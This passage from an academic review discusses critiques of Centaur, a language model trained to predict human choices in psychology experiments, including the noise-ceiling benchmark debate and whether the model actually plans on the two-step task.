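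The lack of mechanisms is a particular problem for a model of bounded agents. Orr and colleagues point out that "bounded rationality" means little unless a theory specifies the bounds. Critics in a Science news report (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Transcripts of memory tests show where people usually fail, and Centaur can learn to predict those failures. But the whole list of digits remains in its input, and nothing in its design forces it to forget any of it. Its forecasts may therefore be wrong for lists longer than those in its training data.

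*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur performs 160 different tasks. It argues that Centaur has only one task, which is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. The paper accepts that such models may become increasingly accurate at predicting behaviour, but questions what Centaur's generality means.

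In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring humanlike mechanisms from humanlike output. They gave five other language models a description of the two-step task, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur without any training on Psych-101. The comparison covered only 300 human decisions. They also estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. This is a poor way to measure a model's uncertainty, so the scores are only rough evidence that those models match Centaur.

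They also propose a numerical score for cognitive plausibility, which gives half the weight to whether a system contains the mechanisms a chosen theory requires. A system with none of them can score only about 0.5 out of 1, even if it covers every domain and matches human performance perfectly. Anyone who thinks accurate prediction is enough will reject those weights, so the score doesn't resolve the disagreement.

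### Using the model as a benchmark

Oh and Gobet defend using models like Centaur for a more modest purpose, to estimate the noise ceiling in a given experiment so that researchers can see how much a theory leaves unexplained. Binz and colleagues had done this for choices between two products. Oh and Gobet agree that these models are not theories of cognition and don't explain how people choose.

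This ceiling, like others estimated with a trained model, may be too low, because a better predictor might find more structure. Oh and Gobet's models all level off at about the same accuracy on familiar experiments, which suggests that they are near a ceiling. But the models share a general design, a dataset and a training objective, so they could all miss the same patterns. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the data may contain regularities that this kind of training can't extract. They also consider the estimates unvalidated for types of experiment outside the training data.

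The gap between a theory and the language model can also mislead researchers when only the model is given a person's earlier choices. If much of the gap comes from people repeating their choices, a researcher who revises the theory's treatment of risk to close it addresses the wrong cause. It is better to give the theory a tendency to repeat choices before comparing the two.

### Does the predictor plan?

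Neither side's position implies that Centaur plans. If it is only a statistical model of behaviour, it could have learned what planners tend to do without learning to plan. If it is a good estimate of predictability, it still only provides a number to compare theories with. Its behaviour on the two-step task doesn't settle the question either, because a rule with four entries can produce the pattern that researchers look for:

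| What happened on the last trip | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Other ship |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Same ship |

A planner tends to choose this way because treasure on a planet makes the ship that usually goes there more attractive. But a model could learn the four entries from transcripts without multiplying the chance of reaching a planet by the chance of finding treasure there.

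Centaur's scores don't establish whether it fails to capture people's planning. In five experiments on sequential decisions, including versions of the two-step task, it gets 32% of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction, compared with 56% in eight experiments on decision-making such as lotteries. But it gets only 30% of the way in three experiments on learning from examples and cues, which don't require planning ahead. The specialised models score 11% in both of the groups where Centaur scores lower, so people's choices in those experiments may be harder to predict.

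Brain scans provide some evidence about what Centaur represents. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. But both Centaur and the brain must track which planet the person reached and whether there was treasure, so their activity could be related even if only the person was planning. Da Pelo and colleagues report that language models without Centaur's training can also reach high alignment.

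A change partway through the task, such as an announcement that the red planet has run out of treasure, would distinguish planning from the four-entry rule. A planner would immediately avoid the ship that usually goes there, while the rule's predictions would still depend on the last trip. If Centaur's forecasts changed correctly, researchers could then alter its internal record of where each ship usually flies, much as Jenner and colleagues altered a chess network's record of future moves, to see whether its forecasts change to match. The planning calculation needs only a few multiplications and additions, so a network might do it in a single pass, without an external search.
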